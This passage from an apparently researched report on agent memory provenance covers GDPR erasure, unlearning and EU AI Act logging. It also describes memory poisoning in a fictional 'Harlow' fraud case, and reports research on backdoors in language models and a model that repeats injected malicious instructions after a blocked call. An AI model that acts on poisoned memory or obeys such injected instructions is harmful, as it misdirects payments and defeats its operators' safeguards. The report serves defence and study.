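Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent, with exceptions including data that a company must keep by law. By contrast, Ouyang and Hou explain that MemLineage's log keeps the original leaf even after a deletion, so that an attacker can't remove an entry unnoticed.

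The leaf is only a hash, so the company can still delete the text from the memory store. But the remaining hash may still be personal data, because a plain hash of a short message can reveal the message. If the message contains a five-digit door code, for example, anyone who knows the rest of the sentence can hash all 100,000 versions and look for a match. Adding a *salt*, a long random value, before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the salt secret and later deletes it.

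MemLineage's signature covers a random value, which would serve much the same purpose if the company deleted the whole record. But each record also includes a plain hash of its original source, so if another memory from the same source survives, its record still contains a hash of the erased text. The deletion marker needs care too, because a reason such as "Alice asked us to remove her door code" is itself personal data.

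The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted final guidance on a similar problem in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) apply only in part to a chain that one organisation controls, but the EDPB suggests that their safeguards could help there too. It prefers to keep the data outside the chain, with only a proof of its existence inside. The guidelines assess three techniques:

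| What stays in the log | What the company deletes | EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Salted or keyed hash | The data and the salt or key | The hash is personal data, but nobody should be able to link it to the original after the deletion, unless the secret leaked or someone breaks the algorithm |
| Encrypted data | The decryption key | It is still personal data, and becomes unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption |
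| Commitment that reveals nothing about the data | The data and the secret value that opens the commitment | Nobody can recover or recognise the data |

An erasure request therefore requires more than a deletion marker. The remaining data must be effectively anonymous, meaning nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. Its advice on hashes is unclear, because one passage recommends keyed hashes as proofs of existence and another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain.

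Draft guidance from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adds that the answer can depend on who holds the data. The risk of identification must be insignificant but needn't be zero, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026). Under this approach, a salted hash could be anonymous for an outside auditor but personal data for the company that still has the salt and the original.

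### Removing something from weights

Weights have no entry to delete and no key to destroy, so a company has to undo the training or try to counteract it.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter | Everything learned in that fine-tuning | Useful lessons go too |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since the checkpoint | Repeating the later training without the bad data |
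| Train in separable parts | Everything learned by the affected part | Each part learns from less data |
| Approximate unlearning | An uncertain share of the unwanted behaviour | Possible damage to other abilities |

The first two methods work only if the remaining weights were never trained on the withdrawn source. The training record helps to check this, because its batch order shows which checkpoint came before the first example from that source.

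Separable training dates from 2019, when Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. To erase an example, the company retrains only the model that used it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the example was added. Running many large language models for every answer would be expensive, but a company could apply the same idea by training a separate adapter for each office.

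Approximate unlearning trains the existing model to suppress what it learned from the withdrawn data. Zhao and colleagues tried several methods on a LoRA adapter for tool use. Retraining without the withdrawn data scored 91.8% on their test of suppression. LUNE, the best compromise, scored 86.4% in about an eighth of the computing time.

A company that has trained on its agent's traces needs to repair the agent's stored memories as well as use unlearning on the weights. With LUNE, an unlearning method, alone, 83% of later actions still used withdrawn information, because summaries and other stored items remained available. Repairing only the stored memories prevented agents from using those items but left the weights almost unchanged.

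### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

All these methods assume that the company knows what to remove. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor could also remove others. The researchers used six models, each with up to eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the mood or letter case of the text, or produced a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by ordinary text.

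Training against one backdoor's trigger often disabled other backdoors as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger also stopped the French one, but the same amount of training on clean text did not. The method also worked on backdoors introduced during pretraining. The researchers suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's too.

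The fixed-sentence backdoors, such as one that produced "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived when other kinds were removed. A Harlow backdoor that always pays the same account might survive in the same way. All the triggers in the study also consisted of three rare words, so the models may just have learned to ignore that pattern, which an ordinary supplier's name would not fit.

### Whether removed content comes back

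Unlearning can hide information without removing it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on other such facts, which weren't in the new training data. Later fine-tuning on related material could therefore revive content that a company believed it had removed.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that even an agent with clean weights and memory may recover the withdrawn information through a search, a database or a link in an old trace. If the attacker's letter is still in the company's inbox, the agent can read it and write the Harlow summary again. The company should remove the letter and repair the memory before it retrains, or new payment traces could carry the false account into the next adapter.

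There is little evidence on how often this happens over time. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a direct audit of deleted agent memories didn't test whether they recurred later. The company can test for it by giving the agent a Harlow invoice and a simulated bank after every update to its memory, skills or weights.

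## What does keeping provenance cost in storage, speed and privacy?

A company can withdraw everything derived from a bad source only if it still has the records that connect them, sometimes months after the event. Keeping those records takes little disk space or computing time. The bigger concerns are the staff time required and the privacy risk of holding sensitive information from many systems in one place.

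### How much space the records take

The storage figures below are estimates for an agent that runs 1,000 tasks a day and writes two memories per task. The first estimate is for a signed memory record with eight parents, using the fields Ouyang and Hou list for MemLineage.

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 16 |
| Writer (assumed size) | 16 |
| Hashes of the source and the prompt | 2 × 32 = 64 |
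| Trust level | 1 |
| Eight parent identifiers | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| Eight weights (assumed size) | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Time | 8 |
| Random value | 16 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Total | 377 |

Field labels might bring this to 500 bytes, not counting the memory's own text. The agent would then add 1 MB of records a day, or 365 MB a year. Each extra parent takes 24 bytes, so a record listing 100 items from the prompt would still need less than 3 KB, which is small enough that storage is no reason to leave parents out.

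A full trace is much larger. Suppose a task takes 50 model calls, and each adds 2,000 tokens of new text to the prompt. At about four bytes per token, the trace takes 50 × 2,000 × 4 = 400,000 bytes, or 400 KB. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is 400 MB a day, or 146 GB a year.

This assumes that the harness stores each piece of text once. The model receives the whole prompt again at every call, and a simple logger may save it each time. The same task would then take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) × 4 bytes, or 10.2 MB, about 25 times as much. Storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash avoids this.

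For fine-tuned weights, a company can keep an index of compressed gradients to help find the training examples behind a behaviour. In SimpleLoRIF, Reddy and colleagues reduce each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 table, then approximate its 1,024 numbers with two lists of 32, leaving 64 numbers per layer. If the index covers seven layers in each of the last four transformer blocks and stores each number in four bytes, one example needs 64 × 7 × 4 × 4 = 7,168 bytes. A million examples need about 7.2 GB, compared with 115 GB without the second compression step.

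Using only four blocks loses little accuracy. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the gradients could predict which maths questions a model would start answering correctly after training. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little more.

A company can also rebuild the index if it still has the training examples and the weights, but old weights may take far more space than the index. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. A company that retrained all the parameters every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would need roughly 10 TB of additional storage a day to keep every version.

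| What the company keeps | Estimated size | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | 0.5 KB per memory | Who wrote this memory, when and from which listed sources? Which later memories list it as a parent? |
| Full trace | 400 KB per task | What did the source say? What else was in the prompt? Would the agent have acted differently without it? |
| Gradient index | 7 KB per training example | Which examples push the weights towards this output? |

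Companies are likely to delete traces first, because they are the largest of the three and contain the most personal data. The signed records would still show that one memory came from another, but nobody could reread the source or rerun the task.

Deleting a trace early could also break the provenance trail. In the Harlow case, the summary's record lists the intake trace as its source, and only that trace contains the name and hash of the vendor document. With a 30-day limit, the company would delete the trace of 3 March on 2 April, the day the compiler produced the payment skill. Copying the document's name and hash into the summary's record would preserve the link and take less than 100 bytes.

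### How much time the checks take

Ouyang and Hou timed MemLineage on a single processor core. The median times were about 214 microseconds (millionths of a second) to write a memory, 82 to verify one, and 718 to check eight retrieved memories. A write and an eight-memory check together take less than a millisecond, compared with their estimate of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a call to a large model.

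Verification time consists almost entirely of the signature check, at 81 microseconds per memory. Signing accounts for only 27 of the 214 microseconds that writing takes, although Ouyang and Hou say it dominates write time. Their suggestion to sign memories in batches would therefore save at most about an eighth of that time.

The paper's figures for inclusion proofs, which show that a memory is in the log, are less reassuring. Making a proof took 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 298.7 with 256. The time rose 18-fold while the log grew 16-fold, which fits linear growth. The paper says the time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, but then it would only have doubled, since log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 256 is 8.

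The proof grows only logarithmically, so the software may be recomputing much of the tree each time. If the time to make a proof keeps growing linearly, one proof from a log of a million entries would take about 1.2 seconds. MemLineage's design calls for checking a proof for every retrieved memory, and making new proofs for eight memories would take more than nine seconds.

The 718-microsecond figure apparently leaves out the time to make proofs, because eight signature checks take about 646 microseconds and eight proofs would add at least 131, which together exceed 718. Saving the tree's intermediate hashes should fix the problem and would take about 64 bytes per entry. These projections are based on measurements at only two log sizes, so an operator should time the software on a large log before relying on it.

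### Judges, retries and people

The write time also excludes the call to the judge model that sets the parents' weights. A 100-millisecond call would take nearly 500 times as long as the rest of the write. The agent doesn't have to wait for it, provided the software treats the new memory as untrusted until the call finishes.

A judge reads at most 20 parents of 2,000 characters each, or roughly 10,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs one cent per write, or $20 a day for the example agent. The Coarse method avoids this cost but marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

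Refused actions also slow the agent down. Ouyang and Hou ran six banking cases with gpt-5.3-codex to compare ways of recovering from a blocked call. When the software removed the untrusted text and let the model try again, the model often repeated the malicious instruction, and the software refused an average of 5.17 calls per case. When the software instead replaced the bad value with a trusted one, refusals fell to an average of 0.33 per case, with an average of 0.33 repairs. Each extra attempt requires another model call, so the choice of recovery method affects speed far more than the signatures do.

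Human review is likely to cost the most. MemLineage can send a doubtful action to the user, and the agent then waits for a reply. Leong's detector, which checked for a memory lookup before an email, flagged about a quarter of harmless sessions. If the example agent's checks flagged the same share, staff would review about 250 tasks each day. At two minutes per task, that is more than eight hours of work, or over $300 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. A more accurate judge could pay for itself by reducing reviews.

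### What the records reveal

Traces are the most sensitive records because they hold whatever the agent read, including customers' letters, medical details, source code and passwords that a tool returned by mistake. A file that only the personnel department may open can end up in a trace that every engineer can search, because the file's access rules don't carry over when the trace is moved to a central log.

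Leaving the content out of a provenance record doesn't remove all the personal data. The example record in Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* covers one lookup of a customer's file and stores a hash of the file instead of its contents. But the source address ends in the customer's number, and other fields give the time, the agent and the purpose (answering an inquiry). A reader can tell that customer 12345 probably contacted the company around then. The example sets an expiry date three years later.

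Citations can reveal who said something. Suppose a company's agent learns the skill "Check the warehouse manager's stock figures before ordering" from a session in which a clerk complained about the figures. The skill doesn't name the clerk, but its citation leads to that session. The manager may need to read the skill, but doesn't need to see who complained.

Anyone who has a plain hash of short or predictable text, such as Alice's five-digit door code, can recover the text by trying every possibility. MemLineage's hash of a memory's source has this weakness, but its hash of the whole prompt is harder to reverse because an outsider would have to guess much more text.

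The lineage graph can also expose working relationships, even if it hides every document title and shows only departments and outside organisations. If the finance team's agent suddenly starts using files from a law firm and a competitor, an employee who sees the graph could guess that their company is discussing a merger with that competitor. Replacing names with code numbers helps only a little, since colleagues may recognise the pattern of who worked with whom and when.

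### Protecting the data without losing the trail

A company can store a reference to a document instead of its content, so the document stays in its original system, under that system's access rules and deletion dates. This works well for internal files that the company controls. The company still needs its own copies of outside documents, which may change or disappear and are more likely to be poisoned.

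Limiting access by source restricts who can follow each link in the provenance record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU AI Act, advises companies to define who can access logs and under what conditions. A trace that draws on two restricted files should require permission for both. But poisoned content often spreads across departments, and an investigator with access to only one department couldn't trace it into the others. The company needs an emergency procedure for granting wider access, with its own log of who used it.

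Microsoft's toolkit applies a related rule during a session by letting the sensitivity label rise but never fall. Once the agent reads a confidential record, the session stays confidential until it ends. Applying this rule to stored traces would be safe, but it would bar most staff from a trace even if only one of its 50 steps used a confidential file.

Salting the hashes stops people from guessing the text behind them and takes little extra space, perhaps 32 bytes per record. But two records of the same document then have different hashes, so an investigator who finds one poisoned file can't simply search for matching hashes or send the hash to other companies as a warning.

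If the company still has the salts, it can hash the poisoned file again with each one and compare the results with the stored hashes. A computer can calculate a million short hashes in seconds. Using one secret key for all the records is simpler, because identical documents then have identical hashes within the company. But anyone who steals that key can test guesses against every record, and destroying it to protect one person's data would make all the other records harder to use.

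Deleting traces early leaves less data for a thief to steal, but it also limits how late a company can investigate. Poison can sit in memory unused for months, and the Harlow fraud came to light only when the real supplier complained. A single time limit for all traces makes little sense when agents still use artifacts that came from some of them. The company could delete most traces after a set period but keep those from runs that read outside documents and contributed to a current memory, skill or adapter. Microsoft's example record has a field for a legal hold, which could preserve evidence once an investigation has begun.

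Microsoft Purview also has retention policies that can keep or delete users' prompts and Copilot's responses. A setting like this controls how long the conversation is kept, but a company must also check how long its agent keeps the memories and skills derived from it. Otherwise, those memories and skills may outlast the record of where they came from.

### What EU law requires companies to limit and to log

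The GDPR gives people a right to erasure. It also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The possibility that prompts might help a future investigation is a weak reason to keep all of them indefinitely.

By contrast, the EU AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Harlow payment agent would probably not count as one. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. The table summarises four of the Act's articles, based on RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

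| Article | Whom it binds | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers that train models with data | Manage the data properly, including its origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | None in this article |
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | None in this article |
| 19 | Providers | Keep automatic logs that are under their control | Six months |
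| 26 | Deployers | Keep automatic logs that are under their control | Six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Both retention duties apply unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

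None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

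The same regulation restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. It also adds an article that exceptionally allows providers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. They must document access to the data and delete it when they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provenance record could help them find the copies to delete, as long as the record doesn't contain the sensitive data.

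Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not a full copy of every prompt. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, and that records should also show how people delegated tasks, supervised the system and corrected it. Such records could explain failures that a tool log would miss, but keeping them would also mean monitoring employees more closely.

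Companies may also keep logs for longer than the Act requires because they follow a template. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* sets a minimum of three years for audit logs and cites Article 12 alongside Colorado law, although Article 12 contains no such period. Three years of full traces from the example agent would take about 440 GB, compared with 73 GB for six months. The disk space is affordable either way, but with the longer period, six times as many traces could be stolen.

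A company should decide what to log before the system runs, because Articles 19 and 26 cover the logs the system generates automatically. If those logs include applicants' full letters, deleting the letters after a month could conflict with the six-month rule, unless data protection law requires the deletion. A hiring agent could instead log the time, the software versions, a reference to each letter and a salted hash. The letters would stay in the personnel system, with their own deletion dates.
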